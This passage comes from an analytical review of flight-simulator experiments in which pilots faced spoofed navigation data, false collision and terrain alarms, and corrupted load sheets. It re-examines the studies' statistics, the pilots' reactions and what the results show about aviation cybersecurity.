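For their main test of performance, Gontar and colleagues combined the warned and unwarned flights. The attack group turned too early on 9 of 20 flights and the no-attack group on 3 of 22. From these counts:

odds ratio = (9 ÷ 11) ÷ (3 ÷ 19) ≈ 5.2

relative risk = (9 ÷ 20) ÷ (3 ÷ 22) ≈ 3.3

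An attacked flight was about 3.3 times as likely to end in an early turn as a flight without an attack, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). This relative risk is easier to interpret than the odds ratio, which is larger because early turns were common. The odds ratio does not mean that attacked flights were five times as likely to turn early.

This test wrongly treats 42 flights by 21 pilots as 42 independent observations. A pilot who turns early once may well do so again, in which case the true p-value is higher than 0.04. Combining the warned and unwarned flights also hides where the groups differed. On unwarned flights, 4 of 10 attacked pilots turned correctly, against 11 of 11 in the other group. If the six early turns had been distributed at random among the 21 pilots, the chance of all six being in the attack group would have been about 0.4%. On warned flights the groups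 did about equally well, at 7 of 10 and 8 of 11. The researchers' statement that the attack group did worse "regardless of the warning" is therefore wrong, because the whole difference comes from the unwarned flights.

That strengthens the case that the attack had an effect, because the unwarned comparison counts each pilot only once. Gontar and colleagues also report that more than half of the unwarned pilots under attack thought they had overshot the beacon and immediately turned left. The timing of these turns supports an effect of the attack, since a general weakness in navigation would not make pilots turn just after the needle swung.

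An early turn does not necessarily lead to an accident. The simulation stopped soon after the turn, so nobody knows how many of these pilots would have noticed and corrected the mistake, or how soon a controller watching the radar would have stepped in.

### Does the warning help?

Pilots turned correctly on 15 of 21 flights with a warning and on 15 of 21 without one. Gontar and colleagues conclude that the warning had no main effect, meaning no effect averaged over the two groups. But with the warning, correct turns rose from 4 to 7 in the attack group and fell from 11 to 8 in the no-attack group, where it was a false alarm. The two groups therefore performed about equally well when warned, but about half of the narrowing between them came from the false alarm making the unattacked pilots worse.

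Neither change is large enough to rule out chance. For the attack group, a test that treats the warned and unwarned flights as independent gives p ≈ 0.37. The same pilots flew both, so a better test would count how many improved and how many got worse, but the published table does not link each pilot's two flights. Even in the most favourable case, where three pilots improved and none got worse, p = 0.25. In the no-attack group, all 11 pilots turned correctly without the warning, so three got worse with it and none could have improved, which also gives p = 0.25.

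The researchers nevertheless believe that a correct warning might help and that a false one causes confusion. Both ideas are plausible and fit the direction of the results, but the experiment was too small to confirm them. If a warning raised the success rate from 40% to 70%, a new experiment would need about 42 pilots in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

If both changes are real and about as large as they look, a true warning prevents an early turn on about 30% of flights, and a false one causes an early turn on about 27%. Nearly half of the warnings would then have to be true for them to prevent as many early turns as they cause, and warnings from a detector of rare attacks are unlikely to be true that often.

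The order of the flights may also have made the warning look less useful than it is. Some pilots heard the warning on their first test flight and flew the second without it, but they may still have been suspicious on the second.

### Workload and trust

The workload ratings give clearer evidence that a warning matters. Under attack, the average rating fell from 48.9 without a warning to 41.7 with one. With no attack, it rose from 24.1 to 37.0. These opposite changes are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), so the warning's effect on workload seems to depend on whether there is an attack.

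The experiment shows fairly convincingly that a false alarm increases the pilot's workload (p = 0.003), but only suggests that a true warning reduces it during a real attack. Gontar and colleagues report p = 0.049 for the reduction, from a one-sided test, which counts only a fall in workload as evidence. They used two-sided tests unless they stated otherwise, and a two-sided test here would give about 0.10.

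The researchers explain the pattern by consistency. A warning during an attack matches what the pilot sees, as does silence when nothing is wrong, but a false alarm or an unannounced attack does not. This explains the direction of the changes but not the levels. Correctly warned pilots gave a slightly higher average rating than those who heard a false alarm, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.56). If only consistency mattered, their average would have been lower, but they still had to find out what was wrong and respond to it.

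Pilots also varied more than the paper suggests. Gontar and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5.85 points for the unwarned attack group's workload ratings, but that figure, like those for trust and gaze, fits the published p-values only if it is a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. For ten pilots, the standard deviation would then be about 18 points. On that reading, the 25-point gap between attacked and unattacked pilots on unwarned flights has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10 to 39. The attack clearly raised workload, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

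Average trust on unwarned flights was 3.95 out of 7 under attack and 5.49 without one, the only significant difference among the comparisons. Averaged over the two groups, trust was practically the same with or without a warning. Gontar and colleagues infer that an unannounced attack damages trust more than a false alarm does. That may be true of a single false alarm, but no pilot heard more than one, and they expect that more would have reduced trust considerably. False alarms are common in practice, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, because designers set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything dangerous.

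### Where the pilots looked

On unwarned flights, pilots under attack spent 35% of their measured glance time on the basic flying instruments and 47% on the navigation instruments, compared with 60% and 27% for pilots who were not under attack. The pilots were flying by hand, so watching speed and altitude less would make them slower to notice a drift, although checking the navigation instruments was a reasonable response to a needle moving oddly.

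A false alarm had a similar effect, significantly cutting the share for flying instruments from 60% to 39% (p = 0.024). For attacked pilots, the published test statistics imply that the warning raised this share by only about five points, to the "about 40%" in the table. The gaze data only weakly support the claim in *Safety vs. Security* (2019), an earlier paper by the Oxford team, that the Munich result shows warnings can help to mitigate the loss of monitoring. The warning significantly changed monitoring only in pilots who were not under attack, and it made their monitoring worse.

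The gaze results are also inconsistent. After a false alarm, the shares for flying and navigation add up to 62%, which should leave 38% for the system displays, compared with 13% on flights with neither attack nor warning. Yet Gontar and colleagues report that attention to the system displays was highest on those ordinary flights, and that attacks and warnings left pilots no attention to spare for them. Perhaps the researchers divided by the whole 25 seconds, so that time spent looking at a chart or out of the window lowered all three shares.

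The discrepancy makes the false alarm's effect unclear. If pilots really spent 38% of their glance time on the system displays, they were checking the aircraft, which is a sensible reaction to a warning that its systems might be compromised. If they neglected those displays, the researchers' concern about attentional tunnelling, in which one problem absorbs nearly all of a person's attention, is more persuasive.

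Later researchers have sometimes misreported the Munich figures. Durieux and colleagues took the trust and gaze averages from the flights with neither attack nor warning and presented them as results for spoofing without a warning. In their own experiment, students spent about 71% of their glance time on the main flight data during spoofing, which the researchers considered in line with Munich's 60%. The correct Munich figure is 35%, so the two experiments' results point in opposite directions, although the experiments also grouped the instruments differently. *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* also says that the attack did not delay responses to alarms, but the Munich team did not measure those response times.

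### Which way does experience bias the result?

The attack group had much more flight experience, averaging about 6,060 hours against 950, which could bias the comparison in either direction. A few veterans somewhat inflate that group's average, since its members ranged from 270 to 23,000 hours, but the imbalance is still large.

If experience helps pilots recognise false data, the attack group had an advantage and the attack's true effect is larger than it appears. Durieux and colleagues found that their more experienced students responded faster to spoofing. In *Investigation of the Impact of an Undetected Instrument Landing System Failure* (2025), a Polish team simulated a faulty receiver that showed a perfect approach while the aircraft drifted off course, and reported that experienced pilots noticed sooner. That finding depends heavily on one airline captain with about 7,000 hours, since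 the other five participants had 94 to 167 hours in aeroplanes.

The comparison could instead exaggerate the attack's effect, because the Munich pilots had to fly by hand, a skill that fades in airline work. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues at the same Munich institute had 57 airline pilots hand-fly an ILS approach. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains strayed outside the licensing limits, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged about 15,000 flight hours and the first officers about 3,400, but the captains had made only 3.4 landings in the previous month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. A larger study of 126 pilots, *Flying the Needles* (2016), also found that recent practice predicts this kind of precision better than total hours do. If the veterans in the attack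 experiment were out of practice, they might have found the approach harder even without an attack.

Gontar and colleagues report total flight hours but not recent hand-flying, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. The bias probably affects the early turns less than the other measures. The same attack group made seven correct turns out of ten when warned, which poor handling skills would not explain, and the unwarned pilots turned just after the swing. Workload, trust and gaze could more easily differ between older and younger pilots for reasons unrelated to an attack.

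The team may already have the data to settle part of this, because pilots also rated their workload and trust after the three ordinary flights. Comparing the two groups' ratings from those flights would show whether the groups differed from the start, but the published results cover only the two test flights.

The imbalance also affects what we can conclude from the experiment about warnings, because only the less experienced pilots heard a false alarm and only the more experienced pilots heard a true one. More experienced pilots might have dismissed a false alarm that unsettled a pilot with a few hundred flight hours.

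### What the pilots said they lacked

After the last flight, Gontar and colleagues asked the pilots what would have helped them and what else they would have liked to hear from the controller. The pilots wanted to know more about their systems and which ones are vulnerable to attack. Some wanted more practice at flying by hand. Others suggested an independent, non-electrical backup, or something like a virus scanner to detect intrusions. The pilots also wanted the controller to tell them more about the attack, including which parts of the aircraft it affected and what the consequences might be. The team later included some of these requests in its proposal for warnings that name the affected system and state how certain the threat is.

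The researchers also conclude that pilots did not consider a cyber-attack when they tried to solve the problem. This is probably true of a first flight without a warning, but they present little evidence for it. Neither question asked what the pilots had thought was causing the swing, and all of them had heard the controller mention a cyber-attack before they answered. The flight paths are better evidence of an earlier failure to notice the problem. Most of the pilots who were attacked without a warning took the swing as genuine and turned.

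## What do airline pilots do when collision, terrain or landing guidance is false?

Most of the unwarned pilots in Munich believed the false needle, which moved without a sound. But two of the three attacks that Smith and colleagues simulated set off alarms that pilots had trained to answer within seconds. Most pilots obeyed at first, then decided that the alarms were false, and many turned the warning system down or off. In the third attack, a false glideslope led to the wrong part of the runway, and 26 of the 30 pilots abandoned the landing. No pilot had an accident, but Smith and colleagues had left out the most destructive attacks.

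*Measuring Operational Realities of Security and Privacy for Deployed Avionics* (Smith, 2018), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, gives the route as London Heathrow to Birmingham, about half an hour in the air. Every pilot flew it four times in the same weather and traffic, once for practice and then once with each attack. The attacks probably came in the order glideslope, collision alerts, terrain alarm, because the interview script follows that order and pilots answered each part straight after the matching flight. If so, two other systems had given pilots false information before they heard the terrain alarm.

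### A terrain alarm on final approach

As the aircraft descended normally towards Birmingham, the ground proximity warning system sounded "Terrain, Terrain, Pull Up" between 450 and 500 feet above the ground. Pilots are trained to respond by climbing steeply to a safe altitude, which means abandoning the landing. Twenty of the 30 pilots did this, and they said that procedure had made the choice automatic. They descended to 404 feet on average before climbing, roughly 50 to 100 feet below the height at which the alarm went off. That descent takes four to eight seconds at a normal rate of 700 feet per minute.

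The other ten landed. Seven of them had recognised the alarm as false, and five said the good weather allowed them to disregard it. Landing did not necessarily break any rules, because according to Smith, some airlines require a go-around after this alarm, while others let the crew judge. Below 1,000 feet, a crew may have that discretion if it is completely certain of its position. Three of the ten said they would have gone around in a real aircraft, which would bring the number of go-arounds to 23.

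On the second approach, the alarm sounded again, this time 250 feet higher. Eleven of the 20 pilots switched the system off, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and one went around again, then switched it off for a third attempt. A single false alarm had cut the number of pilots who obeyed it from 20 out of 30 to one out of 20. Nearly all of them would have ignored the second alarm even if it had been genuine.

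Their reasons were mostly good. The alarm was distracting, the land around the airport was fairly flat, and several pilots had flown there before. Most of those who switched the system off said they were sure enough of where they were. In cloud, however, pilots have to rely on other instruments to know their position. Near mountains, a crew misled about its position could be just as sure and also switch the system off, with far worse results.

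Smith and colleagues report in one passage that 12 pilots switched the terrain system off, and in another that 18 did. Twelve is almost certainly right. When the interviewer asked pilots who had switched it off whether they would turn it back on later, 12 said no, and the question did not apply to the other 18. Twelve also fits the statement in *Safety vs. Security* that pilots switched off a safety system in 38% of cases, since 12 terrain systems and 11 collision systems make 23 out of 60 flights.

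Pilots may have no better option than to turn off the system giving false warnings. In the hardware tests reported in *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* (2024), a stream of false terrain warnings kept pilots from reaching their navigation map, and the only known defence in flight was to disable the terrain warning system.

Fourteen of the 30 pilots thought the false alarm had made the aircraft less safe, the lowest figure for the three attacks. The response to the alarm is itself a safety manoeuvre, although some pilots pointed out that a steep climb at high power could take the aircraft towards other traffic.

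### Orders to avoid aircraft that were not there

TCAS gives a traffic advisory, which only points out a nearby aircraft, before it issues a resolution advisory. Pilots must obey a resolution advisory even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. Smith recalls an encounter in which one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS, so the two aircraft moved towards each other.

Pilots can set the collision-avoidance system to full alerts, traffic advisories only, or standby, which effectively turns it off. In the experiment, up to ten false aircraft appeared to approach during the flight. All but one pilot followed every resolution advisory while the system was on full alerts. Those who switched to a lower setting did so after an average of 4.5 resolution advisories, slightly more than the three or four that Smith and colleagues had predicted.

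Of the 30 pilots, 26 turned the system down. Fifteen finished the flight with traffic advisories only and 11 with the system on standby. Nine of those 11 had tried the traffic-only setting first and switched to standby after an average of 2.8 more advisories. The other two went directly from full alerts to standby, one after three orders and the other after six. Of the four who stayed on full alerts, three believed the orders were false but thought it too risky to turn the system down. The fourth did not know that the simulator had a traffic-only setting.

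| Final TCAS setting | Continued on route | Took extra avoiding action | Returned to Heathrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full alerts | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Traffic advisories only | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Standby | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 2 | 30 |

The extra avoiding action included climbing above the planned cruising altitude and turning away from the false traffic, either of which could put an aircraft in the path of a real one. Smith and colleagues list two diversions in their results but mention four when they discuss costs. Two is more credible, because the thesis and the preprint also give that number and it makes the counts for each action add up to 30 pilots. Smith and colleagues cite a UK Civil Aviation Authority estimate that a diversion costs an airline between £10,000 and £80,000.

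Most pilots worked out that the other aircraft were not real, because the controller could not see them, they moved strangely, and the orders to avoid them (resolution advisories) came far too often. In a talk on the study, Smith and colleagues mention a pilot who had received fewer than ten resolution advisories in 17 years of flying. Several in half an hour are therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but the first one is not. The scenario is also less hypothetical than it was in 2020. The University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners* reports that researchers have since triggered false collision alerts on certified equipment. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) describes eight crews near Washington who reported resolution advisories in March 2025, although the cause is disputed.

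Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought the false alerts made the aircraft less safe. They worried about people standing in the cabin during a sudden climb or descent, about being distracted themselves, and about nearby aircraft, which might receive resolution advisories as a result. Controllers are not allowed to direct an aircraft while it is following a resolution advisory, so a false advisory also temporarily stops them from directing it.

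Turning the collision avoidance system down removes these problems but also reduces protection. The traffic-only setting seems a fair compromise, as *Safety vs. Security* argues, because the crew still gets warnings about nearby aircraft. Standby is harder to defend because it removes those warnings too, so the pilot depends on the controller and the view outside. Smith and colleagues cite a 2006 collision over Brazil that happened partly because a failing transponder did not relay collision avoidance messages.

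Of the 26 pilots who had turned the system down, 22 said they would not trust it again later in the flight. One compared the alerts to crying wolf. A crew that thinks this way could keep flying with reduced protection long after the false aircraft had gone, and might land at a busy airport that way. The experiment did not test this, because the flight was short and included no real aircraft on a collision course.

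### A glideslope that ends too far down the runway

In the remaining scenario, the glideslope still sloped at the usual 3 degrees but met the runway 2.05 km beyond the normal touchdown point. The true and false paths are parallel, so the aircraft is too high by the same amount all the way down:

height error = 2,050 m × tan 3° ≈ 107 m, or about 352 feet

The error becomes more obvious as the aircraft gets lower. Ten kilometres before the normal touchdown point, an aircraft should be about 520 metres up, but on the false path it would be at about 630 metres, or 20% too high. Two kilometres before that point, it should be at about 105 metres but would be at about 210, twice the correct height.

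One of the usual cross-checks, calculating the descent angle from forward and vertical speed, does not reveal this error because the angle is still the correct 3 degrees. Comparing height with distance to the runway does reveal it, as do the lights beside the runway, which show two red and two white when the aircraft is on the correct path and four white when it is well above it. Many pilots said everything had seemed fine until they could see the lights.

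The 26 pilots who broke off the first approach did so at an average of 930 feet above the ground. At 700 feet per minute, this left:

930 ÷ 700 ≈ 1.33 minutes, or about 80 seconds

That is how long the pilots had before they would have reached the ground at the false touchdown point. They had less time before passing the normal touchdown zone, which was 1.1 miles away on average. At 130 knots, a typical landing speed, an aircraft covers that distance in about 26 seconds.

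However, the average height and average distance are inconsistent. An aircraft at 930 feet on the false path would still be about 2.1 miles from the normal touchdown zone. Some pilots may have stopped following the path before they climbed away, or the researchers may have measured height and distance from different reference points. The 80-second figure is therefore rough.

Pilots decided to go around at about 1,000 feet on average, allowing a few seconds for them to prepare. Smith notes that pilots often make a final check at that height to confirm that the approach is stable, which forces a decision. The researchers also expected the aircraft to come out of cloud at about that height. We can't tell from the results whether the routine check or the view of the runway did more to help pilots notice the false path.

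The difference would matter a great deal in worse weather. An aircraft on this false path is still 352 feet up when it passes over the normal touchdown point. With the cloud base at 300 feet, as in the German trials, the crew would not see the runway until they had passed that point, so they would have to catch the error earlier by comparing height with distance. Even in the Oxford weather, some pilots went around only once they were over the runway. The pilots said that poor visibility would make the false path much harder to recognise, and that a path ending short of the runway would be considerably more dangerous.

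Four pilots landed from the first approach. They had noticed that they were too high, but they could see the runway well enough to correct with a steeper descent. Such a correction is not always possible. The other 26 chose five different ways to make their next approach:

| Next approach | Pilots | Source of guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Area navigation | 9 | Satellite position |
| Localizer only | 8 | The left-right beam of the ILS, with a distance readout |
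| Visual | 6 | The view outside |
| Surveillance radar | 2 | A controller's instructions |
| VOR | 1 | A radio beacon |

Three of the 26 broke off their second approach as well and landed on the third.

The eight who flew the localizer approach diagnosed the fault most precisely, because the glideslope was the only false part of the ILS. Against a real attacker, though, their choice would have been riskier than it looked, because the localizer might have been false too. The 18 who gave up the ILS were better protected against that, even if many did so only because they could not tell exactly what was wrong. Nine of those 18 switched to satellite guidance, which an attacker could also spoof, but only with a second attack on a separate system.

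No option was clearly the best. A radar approach takes up much of a controller's attention, not every airport offers every type of approach, and a crew short of fuel might have only one more attempt. Still, nearly all the pilots stopped relying on the glideslope. Of the 26 who had gone around, 25 said they would not trust it on another approach. They could decide this without knowing whether a fault or an attacker was responsible. Some had seen faulty glideslopes in ordinary flying, which probably helped.

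### Drilled reactions and improvised ones

Smith and colleagues argue that strict procedures make pilots respond consistently to a terrain alarm, so an attacker can be fairly sure of causing at least one go-around. Their results support this, with some qualifications. Two-thirds of the pilots went around after the first terrain alarm, but a larger share, 26 of 30, broke off the first approach with the false glideslope, which involved no alarm. Pilots also train to break off any approach that looks wrong, so they have practised going around in both situations.

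The alarm had a clearer effect on when pilots went around. The standard deviation of their go-around height was 51 feet with the terrain alarm and 236 feet with the false glideslope, or about 4 and 20 seconds at a descent rate of 700 feet per minute. Part of the difference is that the alarm alerted every pilot at nearly the same height, whereas the false glideslope gave no such signal.

Attackers can disrupt flights more easily if they can predict how pilots will react. A missed approach in a Boeing 737-800 uses about 127 kg more fuel than a successful one, not counting the delay or the second attempt. But making crews hesitate so that they are less predictable would be a mistake, because a genuine terrain alarm leaves no time for debate, and obeying a false one quickly usually wastes only fuel and time.

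Pilots had less guidance after completing the drilled response. They told the researchers that no checklist exists for false TCAS alerts. They had to weigh repeated climbs and descents against losing a safety system, and they chose differently. After the false glideslope, they had several standard approaches available but no rule for choosing one. Their choices varied about equally in the two scenarios, but they felt very differently about the two.

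| Number of pilots, out of 30 | Glideslope | Collision alerts | Terrain alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident that they had made the best decision | 21 | 12 | 24 |
| Significant increase in workload | 6 | 16 | 13 |
| Much distrust of the systems | 5 | 19 | 10 |
| Aircraft less safe | 19 | 28 | 14 |

The first three rows count only pilots who chose the most extreme point on the scale, though pilots could also give answers between points.

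Pilots were very sure of their response to the terrain alarm but much less sure of their response to the collision alerts. The cue-clarity model only partly explains these ratings, because it would count both alarms as easy cases. Pilots were probably less sure about the collision alerts because following a resolution advisory did not end the problem. Another false aircraft soon appeared, and obeying again only added to the workload. After the terrain alarm, a pilot who could see the runway could simply land.

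The same difference may explain why pilots ignored the second terrain alarm but obeyed four or five collision orders. They could check the terrain alarm against the ground below, and some airlines give them discretion over how to respond. They could not rule out a collision just because they saw no other aircraft, and they have no discretion to ignore the order. Pilots seem to obey false alarms for longer when the alarms are hard to disprove and the rules leave no room for judgment. This interpretation fits the pilots' comments, but the experiment did not vary the two factors separately, and the pilots had also become more suspicious by the time the terrain alarm sounded.

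Smith and colleagues describe switching off the warning system as a contradiction. In theory the aircraft was less safe without it, but in practice the crew felt that removing a distraction kept the flight safe. Both can be true, because the pilot can concentrate on flying straight away, while the danger comes only if a real aircraft or hillside appears later. That is unlikely on any one flight but could be catastrophic, and a loud alarm makes it hard for the pilot to weigh this risk against the immediate benefit.

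### How an ordinary crew might differ

The experiment had no control group, which weakens some of the three results more than others. Pilots do not normally switch off TCAS halfway through a flight, so the false alerts almost certainly caused them to do it. The glideslope result is less certain, because pilots using unfamiliar controls may fly some unstable approaches and go around even when the guidance is correct. The practice flight over the same route could have provided a rough baseline, but the published results do not include the number of go-arounds on it.

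The fixed order matters mainly for the terrain alarm. If it came last, more pilots may have landed despite the first alarm than would in ordinary service. Unsuspecting pilots would probably also obey more collision-avoidance orders before doubting them, which would cause more disruption but slow the loss of the safety systems.

A second pilot could change the results in either direction. A pilot flying alone has a strong reason to silence a distracting alarm. In a crew of two, one pilot could talk to the controller and check the map while the other flew, which should make switching off the alarm less urgent. But two pilots who agree that an alarm is false might act on that belief sooner. The published paper reports that 26 of the 30 pilots felt limited by the set-up, but Smith reports that 20 felt somewhat limited and seven not limited at all. Neither account explains the difference.

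Because the experimenter also interviewed the pilots, they could have exaggerated their ratings. Their actions, such as going around, are less open to this doubt, but a sample of 30 volunteers gives only a rough estimate of how common each action is. Eleven put TCAS on standby, which, if the volunteers were a random sample of pilots, would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 20% to 56%.

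In the thesis, Smith concludes from the safe landings that pilots "provide considerable mitigation" against attacks that threaten safety. The later paper uses the same data but calls it unrealistic to rely on humans to close the gap between safety and security. Smith's conclusion in the thesis is reasonable for these attacks in this weather, but the later paper's is better supported as a general rule, because pilots kept the flights safe partly by giving up protection that they might have needed later. Even with no accidents among 30 pilots, the true accident rate could also be as high as 12% per pilot.

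The simulation also left out the help pilots would get from other aircraft and controllers. In the scenario, each pilot was the first to encounter the false glideslope, so the controller had no earlier problems to report. At a real airport, a few unexplained go-arounds in a row would probably lead controllers to stop using the ILS, and later crews would start their approach using different guidance.

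## What do crews notice when data are falsified and no alarm sounds?

Unlike the Oxford volunteers, the pilots in the German and French-Israeli experiments did not expect an attack, and much of the false data reached them without an alarm. On these 15 flights, crews usually caught errors that triggered no alarm when a routine check made them compare two figures, or when a controller was involved. They did badly when the false figure looked like ordinary paperwork, or when nothing prompted them to look at the gauge. No flight ended in danger, and only one crew mentioned cybersecurity.

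### Seven flights from Munich to Hanover

The German Aerospace Center and Qascom, a satellite-navigation company, ran the trials that Buch and colleagues report. Every flight went from Munich to Hanover, with the airline captain monitoring and the actor flying.

On all seven flights, the crew received a revised load sheet before take-off. A load sheet gives the aircraft's weight and how it is distributed, and the crew uses it to set the trim, which balances the aircraft. The revised sheet kept the same total weight but gave a false balance point, which changed the trim setting from 1.6 degrees down to 1.6 degrees up. Six of the seven crews accepted the sheet. With the wrong trim, the nose began to rise during the take-off run before the aircraft reached the speed at which the pilot should lift it.

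The update did not look suspicious, because crews often receive several before a flight. Pilots said they would have queried such a large change in trim on a real flight, but the change was just as visible in the simulator, and only one crew rejected it. The German team concluded that pilots have too few ways of checking whether an update is correct. AIA and ALPA advise pilots to confirm a doubtful text message by voice, but this helps only if pilots doubt the message.

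A false route was much less effective. On two flights, a message proposed a different route and arrival into Hanover, and both crews rejected it. The researchers explain that a crew in flight must agree any route change with the controller, who would not recognise this one. They consider the same message more dangerous before departure, when crews do not usually confirm an update with the controller. They left out clearances that controllers send as text, so the result applies only where crew and controller talk by radio.

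On two flights the team froze the FMS. The map disappeared, the autopilot disconnected, and for three minutes the computer did not respond to the pilots' inputs. Both crews noticed at once, but neither thought of an attack. Once they saw that the aircraft still flew normally and that they could read the radio beacons directly, they treated the failure as routine, because airline pilots regularly practise losing the FMS.

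The corrupted approach could have had the worst outcome. On six flights, the FMS database held the wrong height for the start of the runway, so the approach path met the ground about half a nautical mile too early. Crews could not detect this from the guidance, which showed the aircraft's position relative to the false path. Five of the six captains found the error by comparing the aircraft's height with the approach chart, and their crews went around before reaching the minimum altitude. The sixth captain did not make the comparison, and that crew descended to the minimum, could not see the runway and went around there.

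The false path began at the correct height of 3,000 feet and was 169 feet too low by the runway. On a straight path, the error therefore grows steadily:

height error = 169 feet × share of the final approach already flown

Halfway down, the aircraft would be about 85 feet below a correct height of nearly 1,600 feet, an error of 5%. The false glideslope in the Oxford experiment was 352 feet too high throughout the approach. Five captains caught the smaller error, which suggests the check is useful, but six flights are too few to estimate how often it would work. The check also depends on the chart being right, so it would fail if the chart and the database contained the same mistake. The German team wants airlines to enforce the check strictly and the FMS to display the runway height, so that crews could compare it with the chart before starting the approach.

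The researchers report that crews did not detect most of the attacks at the time, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. There were 21 attacks, three on each of seven flights. The four kinds described so far account for 17, and crews missed only seven of those: six load sheets and one approach. The other four were presumably the false satellite positions, the subject of *IACT Project*. "Most" is correct only if crews missed all four, for a total of 11, or if by "detect" the researchers meant recognising the problem as an attack, which no pilot did.

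### Eight crews on the way to Bergamo

The experiment in *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes* used real two-pilot crews on a simulated cargo flight from Lyon to Bergamo. The captain monitored and the first officer flew.

Twelve minutes after take-off, a controller told crews that their aircraft, level at 29,000 feet, appeared on the ground display at 28,500 feet. The false data had gone to the controller, and the aircraft's three altimeters agreed on the correct height. Crews still doubted their altitude. Some contacted the next controller, and others made checks or asked questions. The mismatch disappeared when they changed frequency. Aircraft at that level may be separated vertically by only 1,000 feet, so a crew that climbed 500 feet to satisfy the controller would have lost half that separation from any aircraft directly above.

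Ten minutes later, a text message that appeared to come from the airline reduced the aircraft's weight without fuel from 57,652 kg to 52,880 kg. Crews use the weight to work out their approach speed, which rises roughly with its square root. With the take-off weight of 62,852 kg as a base, the error in speed would be:

√(58,080 ÷ 62,852) ≈ 0.96

A crew that entered the new weight would fly the approach about 4% too slowly, which reduces but does not remove the margin above a stall. The original weight was the safer figure, so a crew that could not get confirmation lost little by keeping it. Eymoz and colleagues rate the crews' handling of the message as correct overall but do not report how many entered the new weight.

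During the descent, the fuel gauges rose until they showed 800 kg more fuel than the aircraft had, an error equal to about 15% of the fuel it carried at the start. The researchers thought crews might notice at the time, or later when they reviewed their fuel after breaking off the first approach. But this was the only event for which the analysts answered no to every question about recognition and reaction. Because the analysts gave one answer for all eight crews, an individual pilot may still have seen the gauges rise.

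On the approach to Bergamo, the GPS position drifted too slowly for the crews to notice. Eventually the aircraft displayed a message that it could no longer navigate accurately enough. The standard response is to go around. The crews responded correctly to the message, but they could not count on getting one in every such attack. AIA and ALPA point out that modern navigation standards require aircraft to monitor the quality of the satellite position, but that aircraft remain vulnerable to spoofing.

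The weather then improved, and the controller guided the aircraft towards a visual approach. At 1,700 feet, with the runway in sight, each crew received a false terrain alarm to pull up. According to the researchers, all the crews dealt with it correctly. The researchers had listed both going around and continuing by sight among the possible responses.

Eymoz and colleagues conclude that safety was not at risk on any of the eight flights. They credit the crews' habit of settling doubts by comparing information with everyone connected with the flight, especially the controller. The evidence for this conclusion is good for the altitude mismatch, which an isolated crew could easily have made worse, but much weaker for the fuel, because the flight landed at Bergamo as planned and never needed the missing 800 kg. A Boeing 737 burns very roughly 2.5 tonnes an hour, so a crew that believed the gauges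 would have expected about 20 more minutes in the air than it had. The researchers recognise that such a crew could rely on the missing fuel if another attack forced it to divert, but they did not test a diversion.

### Did the cybersecurity course help?

One of the four crews that had studied the computer-based package on cyber threats mentioned cybersecurity once. None of the eight crews realised it was facing a series of attacks, and nobody suggested an attack as a possible cause in the debriefings.

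The researchers had identified in advance two reasons the course might make no difference. Ordinary flying skills might be enough for both groups to do well, or the course might be too weak and both might do badly. Both groups generally coped with the altitude, weight, GPS and terrain events, which fits the first explanation, but did badly with the fuel event, which fits the second.

The experiment could not establish whether the course improved performance. Average scores across all five attacks differed, but there were too few crews to link the differences to the course. The single mention of cybersecurity does not settle the question either. Four of the eight crews had taken the course, so there was a 50% chance that the crew that raised the subject would be one of them even if the course had no effect.

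Three of the four trained crews never mentioned a cyber-attack, although they had just read about the subject and then met five attacks in little more than an hour. In terms of Grazioli's model, reading that attacks exist did not reliably lead pilots to consider one when something looked wrong. They had studied the training package alone, without an instructor, and the fictional rudder problem in the cover story may have given them something else to blame. Some pilots may also have thought of an attack without saying so, but they could have mentioned it privately in the individual questionnaire after the flight.

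In the follow-up survey, eight of the 12 pilots who replied said they were more aware of how attacks could affect flight safety, and at least 11 said they were more aware of the need to report a possible attack. Eymoz and colleagues conclude that the simulator session raised awareness but the self-study package did not.

The session probably did make pilots more aware, but the researchers measured its effect differently from that of the package. They judged the package by whether pilots spontaneously mentioned an attack during a busy flight, and the session by asking pilots directly whether they had become more aware. Pilots who had only read the package might well have said yes to that question too. A fair test would put the same pilots through a second flight, with a new cover story and new attacks, and see whether they thought of tampering.

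### Alarms and procedures

Eymoz and colleagues found that the kind of attack mattered more than the course. They divided their five events by whether the crew had an alarm and a standard procedure. When crews had both, they all identified the problem and handled it correctly. When the alarms or procedures were incomplete, crews' responses varied and could be inappropriate. When crews had neither, they were much less able to identify the problem or deal with it. The German results fit this division fairly well.

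| Alarm and procedure | Event | What the crew had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Frozen FMS (German) | Lost map and autopilot, and a failure that crews practise | Both crews noticed at once |
| Present | Drifting GPS (French-Israeli) | A navigation message that calls for a go-around | All crews responded correctly |
| Present | False terrain alarm (French-Israeli) | The alarm, its procedure and a view of the runway | All crews responded correctly |
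| Partly present | False route (German) | No alarm, but the controller must agree to changes | Both crews rejected it |
| Partly present | Corrupted approach (German) | No alarm, but heights on the chart to compare | Five of six captains caught it |
| Partly present | Altitude mismatch (French-Israeli) | The controller's question and three altimeters | Crews checked and asked, in different ways |
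| Partly present | False weight message (French-Israeli) | A message that contradicted the earlier weight | The researchers' two accounts differ |
| Absent | False load sheet (German) | No alarm and no good way to check the update | Six of seven crews accepted it |
| Absent | Rising fuel reading (French-Israeli) | No alarm and no checklist | Crews did not clearly identify it |

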